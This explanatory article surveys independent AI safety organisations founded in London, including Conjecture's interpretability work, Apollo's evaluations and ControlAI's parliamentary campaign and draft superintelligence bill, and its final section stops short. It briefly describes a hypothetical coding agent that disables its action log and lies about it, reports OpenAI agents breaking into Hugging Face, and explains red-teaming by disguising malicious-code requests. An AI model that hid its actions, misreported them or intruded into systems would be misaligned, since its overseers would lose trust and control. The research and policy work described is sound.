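# Independent AI safety companies and nonprofits founded in London

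## What the London organisations are and how they came about

London has several companies and nonprofits that work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and are independent of the companies that build it. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. ControlAI campaigns for laws against building superintelligence, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the British government on extreme risks. Longview Philanthropy helps wealthy donors decide where to give. Conjecture set out to pay for safety research by selling products, while Faculty, the oldest of the group, mostly builds AI software for clients.

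An independent organisation is a company or nonprofit that no AI developer, university or government owns or runs. It can still sell its services to developers or governments, as some of the London organisations do.

Ownership affects what safety researchers can study and publish. A researcher at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) works for the company whose product they are examining. Its managers decide which questions get staff time, and they can hold back an awkward paper. A civil servant answers to ministers in much the same way. An outside body can in principle study a question that neither the company nor the government wants asked, and publish the answer.

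How far that works in practice depends on funding and access to models. Longview Philanthropy has the strictest written rule on funding. According to its *About* page, it takes no donations from frontier AI companies, their founders or board members, or foundations those people control, and its donors cannot direct or approve its grant evaluations. Apollo Research is in a harder position because its work requires models that belong to someone else. It advertised for an evaluation engineer, with an application deadline of January 2026, to run test campaigns every couple of weeks on models from the major developers. A developer that dislikes the results could presumably stop providing models.

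Apollo now argues that outside testers need to work more closely with developers. In a September 2026 post, summarised on Apollo Research's *Our blog*, it said that tests on a finished model could not have caught cases like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes "embedded" evaluators with the same access as employees. They would see far more than outside testers do but would also depend far more on the developer's cooperation, so the proposal gives up some of the benefits of independence.

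An independent organisation may still keep its research private, but it makes that decision itself. At its launch, Conjecture adopted a policy of "non-disclosure-by-default", under which research stayed inside the company unless a review cleared it for release.

### Technical terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A chatbot that learns to flatter people because flattery earned high ratings during training is mildly misaligned. Apollo worries most about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend. Unlike the flattering chatbot, which conceals nothing, a coding agent would be scheming if it switched off the log of its own actions and then told its supervisor that the log had failed by accident.

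An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model a hundred software bugs and count how many it repairs, or give it an easy way to cheat and count how often it does so. Red-teaming is a less structured search for weaknesses, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. They might present a request for malicious code as a homework exercise to see whether the model still refuses. Both methods examine a model's behaviour, while interpretability research tries to explain that behaviour from the model's internal computations. For example, a researcher might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model states a falsehood, then suppress it and see whether the answers change.

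Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields. A system that outdid the best scientists, engineers and strategists at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it is better than people only at chess.

### The foundings, from 2014 to the present

These organisations built on work already under way in London and Oxford. Google DeepMind grew out of a company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started in London in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014. In Oxford, an hour away by train, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. In 2023 the British government set up its own testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI).

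AISI examines advanced AI models for the government. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and was then called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the government, so it is not an independent organisation, but it hires and funds some that are.

Faculty predates AISI by nine years. It was incorporated on 3 February 2014 as Advanced Skills Initiative, according to the British company register (Companies House, *Company Overview for FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED (08873131)*). Its chief executive, Marc Warner, gives the same year in *hello world* (2019), the post that announced the present name. The business started with a fellowship that taught people with PhDs to use AI outside the university. By 2019 it had completed more than 300 projects for companies and government departments, and it also had a research programme on AI safety. Faculty is unusual in this group because it is a commercial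 AI firm with a safety practice. The consultancy Accenture has since bought it.

Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018, according to the organisation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, followed in 2019. Its *About* page puts its start "five years ago" without saying when that was written. However, EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* notes that the think tank was previously called Alpenglow, and Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a commercial copy of the register entry, gives the company's incorporation date as 11 November 2019.

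None of these three works on AI risk alone. Longview also runs a grant programme on nuclear weapons policy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience covers engineered pandemics as well as AI. The older EA Forum entry also lists climate change, but the think tank now says this is outside its current focus.

Conjecture had a narrower purpose from the start. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced it on 8 April 2022 as a company that "aims to scale alignment research" (Conjecture, 2022). Endole's *Conjecture Ltd* dates the incorporation to 9 March. Most of the founders and first staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that had built openly available language models. They started Conjecture before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and public attention to AI grew, and before the British government had an AI testing body to work with.

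Apollo Research, one of the two organisations founded in 2023, introduced itself on 29 May as a London organisation for evaluations, with a research agenda split between behavioural tests and interpretability. Apollo Research (2023) argued that detecting deception in real models was the most tractable step towards preventing many catastrophic scenarios. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, the organisation made policy recommendations to the Frontier AI Taskforce and presented at the AI Safety Summit, the meeting of governments and AI companies that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

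ControlAI also grew out of the summit, which Apollo attended as a technical adviser. According to ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, it formed in October 2023 to stop the summit giving "responsible scaling policies" the endorsement that large developers wanted. These policies are developers' own commitments to tighten safeguards as their models grow more capable, and ControlAI regarded them as a licence to keep building.

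Since then, new organisations have appeared and some older ones have extended their work to the United States. The London Initiative for Safe AI, whose charitable objects include education in AI safety, became a registered charity on 14 January 2025, according to Open Charities' copy of the register, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. Some start-ups now sell red-teaming or AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems for the organisations that use or sell them. Among the older groups, Apollo had an office in San Francisco by May 2026, Longview's staff work in London and across the United States, and ControlAI runs an American nonprofit alongside its British one.

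| Year | Organisation | Legal form | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Faculty | Private limited company | AI software and consulting, with AI safety research |
| 2018 | Longview Philanthropy | Nonprofit with British and American entities | Advice to major donors; grants on AI and nuclear weapons |
| 2019 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Company limited by guarantee | Policy advice to government on extreme risks |
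| 2022 | Conjecture | Private limited company | Alignment research, with products to pay for it |
| 2023 (May) | Apollo Research | Project under a fiscal sponsor; public benefit corporation since 2026 | Evaluations and research on scheming |
| 2023 (October) | ControlAI | Company limited by guarantee (UK); 501(c)(4) (US) | Campaigns and draft laws on superintelligence |
| 2025 (charity registration) | London Initiative for Safe AI | Charitable company | Education in AI safety |

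### Legal forms

The third column gives each organisation's legal form, which determines whether investors can own part of it and how much it may campaign to change the law.

A company limited by guarantee is a legal structure with members instead of shareholders. Each member promises a small fixed sum, often £1, towards the debts if the company closes. Charity is a separate legal status, which the Charity Commission grants in England and Wales to bodies whose purposes are exclusively charitable and benefit the public. The London Initiative for Safe AI is both a company limited by guarantee and a charity. A company limited by guarantee need not be a charity, and company law alone does not make it a nonprofit. Usually, a clause in the company's own articles prevents members from sharing out a surplus. A private limited company is the ordinary British business, with shares that founders and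 investors own.

The American labels come from the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charitable, educational or scientific nonprofit whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Donors to a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit, get no such deduction, but the organisation has much more freedom to engage in politics.

| Form | Political campaigning | Outside investment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
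| British charity | May press for changes in law or policy that serve its charitable purpose; may not back a party or candidate | No shares to sell; lives on gifts, grants, fees and loans | Normal salaries for staff; trustees usually serve unpaid |
| Company limited by guarantee (without charity status) | Free to campaign, within the rules on election spending | No shares to sell | Salaries for staff and directors |
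| Private limited company | Free to campaign, within the same rules | Can sell shares and pay dividends | Salaries and share options |
| 501(c)(3) | Limited lobbying; no support for or opposition to candidates | No shares to sell | Reasonable salaries; no share of profits |
| 501(c)(4) | Unlimited lobbying for its stated cause; some election activity, so long as it is not the main one | No shares to sell | Reasonable salaries; no share of profits |
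| Project under a fiscal sponsor | The sponsor's limits apply | None in the project itself | Salaries, often with the sponsor as employer |
| Public benefit corporation | Free to lobby, as other companies are | Can sell shares and pay dividends | Salaries and share options |

The first column of rules matters most for ControlAI. A British charity may campaign, but its purpose cannot be to change the law, and ControlAI's main work is drafting bills and lobbying legislators. ControlAI's *About Us* describes it as a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, and both forms allow this work. ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* identifies the company as Secure Future Research Ltd, which is the name to look for in the British register.

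Conjecture explained in 2022 that, of the options its founders had considered, a for-profit company with products on the market suited their goals best because it let them scale investment quickly. At least on paper, a for-profit company need not let investors take over its agenda, which is the usual worry. Register data reproduced by Endole lists Leahy as the sole director and the only person with significant control, although the register would not show what a founder may have promised investors by contract.

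Fiscal sponsorship suits a group that wants to begin work before it has its own charitable status. An established charity receives and administers the donations and takes legal responsibility for how the project spends them, usually for a fee. Apollo Research's 2023 funding appeal, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, names Rethink Priorities, a research charity with 501(c)(3) status, as its sponsor. American donors could therefore fund a new London team and still deduct the gift, but under this arrangement Apollo had no shares to offer.

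Apollo left that arrangement in January 2026 to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) because it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet the demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). A PBC is an American for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This duty is legally binding, but in Delaware, where PBCs usually incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in an unlisted company those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. Anthropic is also a PBC, so the legal form alone does not distinguish an independent organisation from a frontier developer.

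## Conjecture, a venture-funded alignment company

Conjecture's founders wanted investors, and later customers, to pay for alignment research. Two of them, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, had helped start EleutherAI, which released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. The model was one of the largest language models anyone could download at the time. The third founder, Gabriel Alfour, had run Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that worked on the software behind the cryptocurrency Tezos.

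According to Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), the company formed in March 2022 with three founders and five employees. That date matches the incorporation date in the register, though some accounts put the founding in late 2021.

### Investors and control

At its launch, Conjecture named seven backers: Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It did not say how much it had raised. Omega, an anonymous group that later criticised the company, estimated that Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022. In its reply, Conjecture neither confirmed nor disputed the figure.

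The founders promised to study the most advanced models without making them more capable, and to give researchers enough security to develop ideas over several years. In a comment under the launch post, Conjecture said the founders held a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, and planned to keep both indefinitely, even if the company went public. But a company with little revenue still has to raise more money from investors, whoever controls the board.

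### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Much of Conjecture's early research was on interpretability, especially why single neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron in a language model may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated inputs such as legal citations, Korean text and cooking instructions.

Conjecture's team first tried replacing the neuron as the unit of analysis with the polytope, a region of a network's internal states within which the network behaves like a single linear formula. The team found that polytopes mixed meanings less than neurons did, but Conjecture admitted within the year that nobody knew how to use the idea to interpret a network better.

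The next attempt was far more influential. It began from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, and which is a suspected cause of polysemantic neurons. A feature is something the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network can fit in the extra features by giving each one a direction, which is a particular pattern across many neurons, instead of its own neuron.

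Suppose a network represents three features with two neurons. French text produces the pattern (1, 0), so only the first neuron fires. Computer code produces (0, 1), and a date produces (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both French and dates, which would confuse anyone looking at that neuron alone.

Suppose the neurons' activations are (0.6, 0.8). This could mean a date at strength 1, or French at strength 0.6 together with code at strength 0.8. Both explanations give exactly these values, so algebra alone is not enough to choose between them. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* describes a way to choose, which is to assume that only a few features are active at any moment and that their strengths are never negative. The date explanation uses one feature with a total strength of 1, while the other uses two with a total of 1.4, so the method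 selects the date. This is wrong if the text was actually French with some code in it, so the method depends on such coincidences being rare.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to make this choice. It takes the neuron readings, computes a list of feature strengths, and tries to rebuild the readings by adding up a set of learned directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the directions to minimise

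loss = average squared error in the rebuilt readings + α × average feature strength

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and α sets its weight. If α is too low, the autoencoder spreads its explanation over many features, and if it is too high, almost no features activate. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. For example, if one feature has a true strength of 2 and the penalty weight is 1, the best estimate s minimises (2 − s)² + s, which gives s = 1.5.

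Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's interim result in December 2022. They made artificial data from 512 known random directions, or features, in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They trained an autoencoder without giving it those directions, then found the learned direction closest to each true one and averaged the similarities, where 1 is a perfect match. With α between about 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered the true directions. It still recovered nearly all of them when it had up to eight times as many learned directions as there were features, which matters because nobody knows how many features a real model has. The researchers had not expected such a simple method to work.

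Applying the same method to a real language model was much harder. The team trained one with six layers and 31 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards. Because the true features of a real model are unknown, they looked for indirect signs of success, such as whether autoencoders of different sizes found the same features. They mostly did not, and the average similarity never rose much above 0.4. There were also hints that the model held more than 100,000 features, though the team said they were not at all confident in that number. If it was right, they warned, extracting the features of a large model might take more computing power than training the model.

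*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the artificial-data result and released code, because Conjecture's own code was proprietary. It also listed further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. Sharkey then worked with Huben and colleagues on a peer-reviewed study of real language models, which found that the extracted features were on average easier to interpret than single neurons. By then he had left Conjecture, and he later helped found Apollo Research.

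Sparse autoencoders became a standard tool, but their results need careful interpretation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied them to language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing from text. The features looked about as interpretable as those from trained models, and the usual quality scores were similar. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the concept, and even weaker evidence that the model uses it. To show that a model uses a concept, a researcher has to change the feature and check that the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

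### Refine and the eight-month retrospective

Conjecture also tried to produce new researchers. Adam Shimi ran Refine, an incubator meant to help people outside the established groups develop their own alignment agendas. Five people took part in the 2022 pilot. Most said they mainly gained a better understanding of the field and its hardest problems, but Conjecture had wanted radically different research agendas. It did not get them, so it planned no second cohort.

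Conjecture was equally critical of the rest of its work, writing in November 2022 that most of its efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". Its most popular publication, *Simulators*, described language models as systems that imitate many possible writers and characters instead of pursuing goals of their own. It helped newcomers, but according to Conjecture it did little for experienced researchers, who already had their own intuitions about these models. The company had also made its policy on dangerous information binding on all staff and published it as an example for other organisations, but none publicly followed it.

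Though not a charity, Conjecture successfully acted as fiscal sponsor to ARENA and the London cohort of MATS, two training programmes for alignment researchers.

Funding was the more serious problem. Conjecture had spent months seeking money from the usual funders of alignment research, and shaping its research so that they could follow it had slowed the work. In hindsight it thought it should have built products and approached venture capitalists earlier. The retrospective appeared 12 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, when one of Conjecture's investors had just lost his fortune and the field had lost a major source of grants. Conjecture announced a separate product brand, Lemma Labs, and said its products would not require models beyond the state of the art.

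### Cognitive Emulation

In 2023 Conjecture moved most of its research to a new plan. According to Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, developers usually make AI more capable by adding computing power to a system they do not understand, so they cannot predict what the next system will be able to do and may not notice when it becomes dangerous. Conjecture proposed building systems whose abilities stay within a roughly human range and which reason in steps a person would recognise, so that a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

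Under the proposal, a step could run on a neural network or ordinary code, without copying the brain, so long as its result follows the way a person would reason and nothing unexplained happens underneath. Some opaque parts would remain, but the developers would keep them few and record where they are. Conjecture compared this to Rust, a programming language that makes programmers label the sections of code where its usual memory protections do not apply.

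A conventional system for reviewing contracts, for example, reads a contract and gives a verdict. An emulation might list the clauses, compare each with a written policy, explain every conflict and then recommend a change. A lawyer could find the step that went wrong and correct it. If a large language model lists the clauses, though, the lawyer can check the list but not how the model produced it.

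Conjecture wanted to keep its emulations within the human range because laws and institutions already assume human abilities. As a test, it suggested that replacing the people in any arrangement with emulations should not much change how the arrangement behaves. Conjecture did not claim that emulations would be safe without supervision or in the hands of a malicious user. It wanted to use them, under careful control, to speed up research on aligning more powerful AI. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* presented the approach as a way to build powerful AI without superintelligence.

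Wei Dai, a commenter on the proposal, disputed its premise about institutions, arguing that if people knew how to build safe systems out of humans, companies would not be racing to build dangerous AI. He has a point, since an emulation that behaves like a human employee could join the same race. The proposal also barely addresses scale. A million fast copies of a system with human-level abilities could do things that no human institution has had to deal with.

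*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* raised a different worry, arguing that others would copy a successful new design without its safeguards, which would make Conjecture "another horse entering the race". Conjecture had a closely related concern and withheld the technical details to avoid helping developers who were racing to build more powerful systems. As a result, outsiders could not judge whether the plan was feasible.

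Commenters on Conjecture's forum post *Cognitive Emulation* disagreed about whether the approach was wise. One sharply lowered their expectations of the company. They argued that a small group does the most good by making parts that others can use, as Conjecture's interpretability team had done, whereas Cognitive Emulation would help only if Conjecture itself succeeded spectacularly. Another liked the approach because it was so different from everything else, given how little anyone knew about how to solve alignment.

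### What Conjecture shipped

Conjecture's first product was Verbalize, a transcription service released in early 2023. Omega found it easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper. Verbalize had no obvious connection to Cognitive Emulation.

Conjecture's later tools were closer to the plan. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out five phases, ending with Cognitive Emulation. The first was tactics.dev, a platform already open to users, where developers could turn a single instruction to a language model into a working online service. The second was CTAC, a programming language for combining such instructions with ordinary code. It was available to try, but Leahy and Alfour called it an early proof of concept.

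Their best illustration of the idea is Voyager, a system built by others. It plays the video game Minecraft by having GPT-4 write short programs, which it saves and reuses in later tasks. People can read those programs, so in principle they can see what the system has learned and remove what they dislike. But Voyager's library soon filled up with narrow, badly organised programs, including one for catching exactly five fish. Leahy and Alfour took this as a warning that a system can become unmanageable even when people can read each part of it, and the third phase was to find ways to prevent this.

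The fourth phase was mostly research. Leahy and Alfour proposed "Empty Language Models", which would learn patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time and check what the model concluded from each. Conjecture could not afford to train one and was working on adjusting existing models instead. They reported significant progress but gave no experimental results for it. Their account of the first four phases also includes no experiment testing whether programs built with these tools are safer or more predictable than ordinary AI applications, so the central claim about safety remains untested in public.

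### The Omega critique

Omega published its criticism of Conjecture in June 2023, after sending the company a draft, and advised most people to work elsewhere. Conjecture called the draft a "hit piece" and asked Omega to rewrite it as questions and answers. It declined to answer the draft point by point but responded to the main charges.

Omega argued that all of Conjecture's public research put together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, the usual format for unfinished results in machine learning. It complained that Conjecture used evidence selectively and did not say how confident it was in its claims. Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak, pointed out that it had already said so, and objected that Omega was judging a strategy Conjecture had dropped.

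A commenter defended the company on different grounds. He argued that a group making risky bets will produce little until one succeeds, and that Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders had already led several independent researchers to change direction. Omega replied that $10 million and a staff of 20 was a lot to spend on speculation. The later spread of sparse autoencoders supports the commenter's view of that project. It gives less support to Conjecture's decision to move to Cognitive Emulation, since many of its interpretability researchers left afterwards.

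Omega also criticised the company's secrecy. Under the information policy, Leahy was the only person with access to every project, so even staff might not know enough to challenge the strategy. Conjecture answered that it would debate anyone in public, and that in August 2022 it had shared its plans with about 15 grant advisers and the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant programme. This reply did not address the concern about staff. Conjecture also accused Omega of drawing on the confidential August discussions. Omega denied this and said that more than 90% of its post came from public information and its own judgement.

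Omega's third criticism concerned Conjecture's commercial incentives. Omega believed that venture capitalists owned about a third of the company and would expect a return. If a product succeeded, competitors with better models could copy it, and Conjecture would then have to train more powerful models itself or buy them from the developers it criticised. Omega proposed handing control to an independent board if the company grew beyond a set value. Conjecture replied that Omega was blaming the wrong companies. In its view, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it, and anyone worried about a race should campaign for a ban. Conjecture staff later started ControlAI, which campaigns for one. Conjecture did not say in its reply what it would do if safety and revenue conflicted.

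Omega made personal criticisms of Leahy as well, some of them based on confidential sources that readers have no way to check.

### The company since 2024

Conjecture's situation in 2025 and 2026 is much less clear. In March 2026, the newest article listed on its website was still the December 2024 roadmap. The company may have become less active, or it may only have been keeping its work private, as its policy allows.

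Leahy and Alfour wrote the roadmap without Black, but this doesn't show whether he had left. Leahy's position as sole director also doesn't show who does the daily work. Omega's count of at least 22 employees came from LinkedIn in 2023 and is too old to show the company's current size. Conjecture's launch post and retrospective give no sales figures. The accounts filed at Companies House are a better source for the company's size, because even a small British company that keeps its profit and loss account private must state its average number of employees.

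## ControlAI and the campaign to prohibit superintelligence

Andrea Miotti worked on AI policy at Conjecture, a company trying to build a safer kind of AI, before he founded ControlAI in October 2023. ControlAI wanted governments to forbid the most dangerous kind of AI. It opposed the developers' scaling policies at the Bletchley Park summit, and then had to work out what governments should do instead.

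*A Narrow Path*, a policy paper that Miotti and three co-authors published in October 2024, proposes that governments stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would license the training of powerful models and ban steps that could lead to superintelligence, such as using AI systems to improve other AI systems. During those 20 years, states would set up international institutions to keep rivals from breaking the ban. Researchers would only then work towards much more powerful AI that people could still control.

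The Direct Institutional Plan, which followed in 2025, aimed to persuade legislators to pass such laws. According to an EA Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, the plan has two parts. ControlAI drafts policies against superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. It also tries to reach everyone with a role in the democratic process, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and asks each of them to take a public position.

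Miotti explained the reasoning in a March 2026 post (Andrea, 2026). He argued that stopping superintelligence would take money and diplomatic effort, which governments would not commit unless they believed in the danger. Once enough governments were convinced, he wrote, they could ban it at home and negotiate an international agreement with inspections and sanctions, like those that limit nuclear weapons.

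### How the lobbying works

ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament when it began its cold outreach in December 2024. About three of its 9 to 15 employees contacted British politicians, writing to members of all parties to ask for a meeting. ControlAI also gave the public online tools for writing to their representatives, but this brought in few supporters. British subscribers to its mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza and a co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to them.

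At the briefing, an adviser explains why AI scientists and company heads have warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. According to Andrea Miotti, many politicians had never heard of the risk before the meeting. The adviser then asks for a signature on a short statement. MPs and parliamentary staff who saw the wording early predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it, but some did.

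ControlAI encourages signatories to speak out under their own names. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, did so in a 2025 article for the website LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*.

The last step is action in Parliament, which began in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a debate that Lord Fairfax secured on AI risks, including extinction. In Westminster Brief's copy of the debate, a peer urges the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers about an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records. Such debates do not bind the government, but a minister has to reply.

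### What 125 politicians signed

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed on to ControlAI's campaign. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians it briefed who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards.

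That rate excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began, so they do not inflate it. But it covers only politicians who agreed to meet, who were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. The rate therefore gives no good reason to expect half of Parliament to sign if ControlAI briefed everyone.

The statement also calls for much less than ControlAI wants. Its only demand is that Britain keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. It opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps medicine and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security".

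Binding regulation is a weaker demand than a ban, because a developer could obey strict rules on testing and reporting and still build superintelligence. The Labour government had already promised such regulation, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. Even the sentence on extinction only reports what others have said. Some signatories do favour prohibition, and ControlAI's advisers argue for it in later conversations, but a signature alone does not show that a politician supports a ban.

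### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its recruitment was among the fastest and cheapest they had found. The monthly averages below come from dividing their totals by the length of each campaign.

| Campaign | Support gained | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
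| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | About 3 years | 1.4 |
| Results UK (global poverty) | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
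| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's councillor pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 576 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | 18,600 |

The last two rows count councillors and voters, so they are little help in comparing how fast campaigns recruited parliamentarians. Only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, or roughly three a month. Of the other campaigns, the People's Pledge signed up more than twice as many MPs a month, and the Big Ask more than three times as many. ControlAI had also begun briefing politicians by September 2024, before the start date used in the comparison. Counting from then, its overall average falls to about six parliamentarians a month.

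The campaigns differed in difficulty. Most of the public already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began, and the Big Ask asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that they could easily sign. Extinction from AI was a much less familiar subject. ControlAI did well with only three advisers and no insiders to help. Whether it did better than the other campaigns depends on the weight given to novelty, effort and staff numbers.

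Those judgements come from supporters of the campaign who belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI commented on the draft and supplied some of the data. The article discloses this conflict of interest, but its conclusion that ControlAI deserves more funding still warrants caution. The Big Ask also won a climate law within four years of its launch, while Parliament has not yet passed anything ControlAI proposed.

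### The emergency shutdown amendment

Sobel, working with ControlAI, tabled the first legislative proposal on 18 March 2026. New clause 12 (NC12) was a modest amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, co-sponsored by eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs.

NC12 would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, defined as a situation reasonably likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale, seriously weaken national security or cause severe, widespread harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the clause defines superintelligence by its ability to evade human control, endanger national security without anyone directing it, and destabilise relations between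 countries.

The power would apply only after something had gone wrong, and only to data centres in Britain, so a shutdown order would not affect any copies of a dangerous system running in another country. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* similarly objects that a kill switch works only if countries agree when and how to use it. It also reports that the government rejected the idea. The Commons had not considered NC12 by early May, and the cyber security bill itself was still before Parliament at the start of December.

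### What the Sobel bill would do

Sobel next proposed an outright ban. ControlAI published a full draft of the bill on 7 September 2026, and he introduced it the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP outside the government a few minutes to argue for a new law. UK Parliament (2026) lists the motion under "Artificial superintelligence". An MP can introduce a bill this way before Parliament has the full text, so the details below come from ControlAI's draft.

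ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can cause serious damage to British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. A system need not have done any damage or be better than people at most things to qualify. One that could paralyse every government network might meet the definition even if it had no medical skill.

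An American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar uses a definition closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. It covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Most of ControlAI's draft law deals with precursors, the ingredients and abilities that could lead to superintelligence, because a law that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late. It covers three kinds of precursor.

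| Precursor | What it covers | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI; ministers could add others | Major suppliers must record who uses it and report suspicious use |
| Skills | An AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people into serious harm, acquire money or develop dangerous technology, with little human direction | Developers must take precautions against material improvements |
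| Accelerants | Research aimed at letting AI systems develop other AI systems with substantial autonomy | Prohibited |

Suppose a company in London trains a model that becomes much better at breaking into computer networks without human help. If the company intended that improvement, it may have committed the main offence of helping to develop superintelligence. If the improvement was accidental, the law would presume that the company's work had carried a substantial risk, and a court would consider whether the company had been reckless. Ignoring required precautions, such as filtering hacking material out of the training data, would count heavily against it.

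An individual could face life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the models involved to be destroyed. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. A developer could still use AI in research if a person specified or approved the goals and methods before each important stage.

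The Home Secretary would get powers to enforce these rules. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without the company watching, which would make it harder to prepare models for the test. The Home Secretary could also suspend an activity that seemed likely to break the law. If a dangerous skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction to stop the work for six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule.

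The draft would oblige the government to seek an international agreement banning superintelligence and restricting its precursors. Ministers would have to convene or co-host an international meeting in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament on progress. Because they would only have to seek an agreement, they could comply without ever reaching one.

The draft's clause on penalties for ignoring the precautions cites the wrong subsection, one about the government's duty to review its own risk assessment. The error is easy to correct, but it suggests that nobody had prepared the text for immediate enactment.

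### The letter, the refusal and the missing second reading

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

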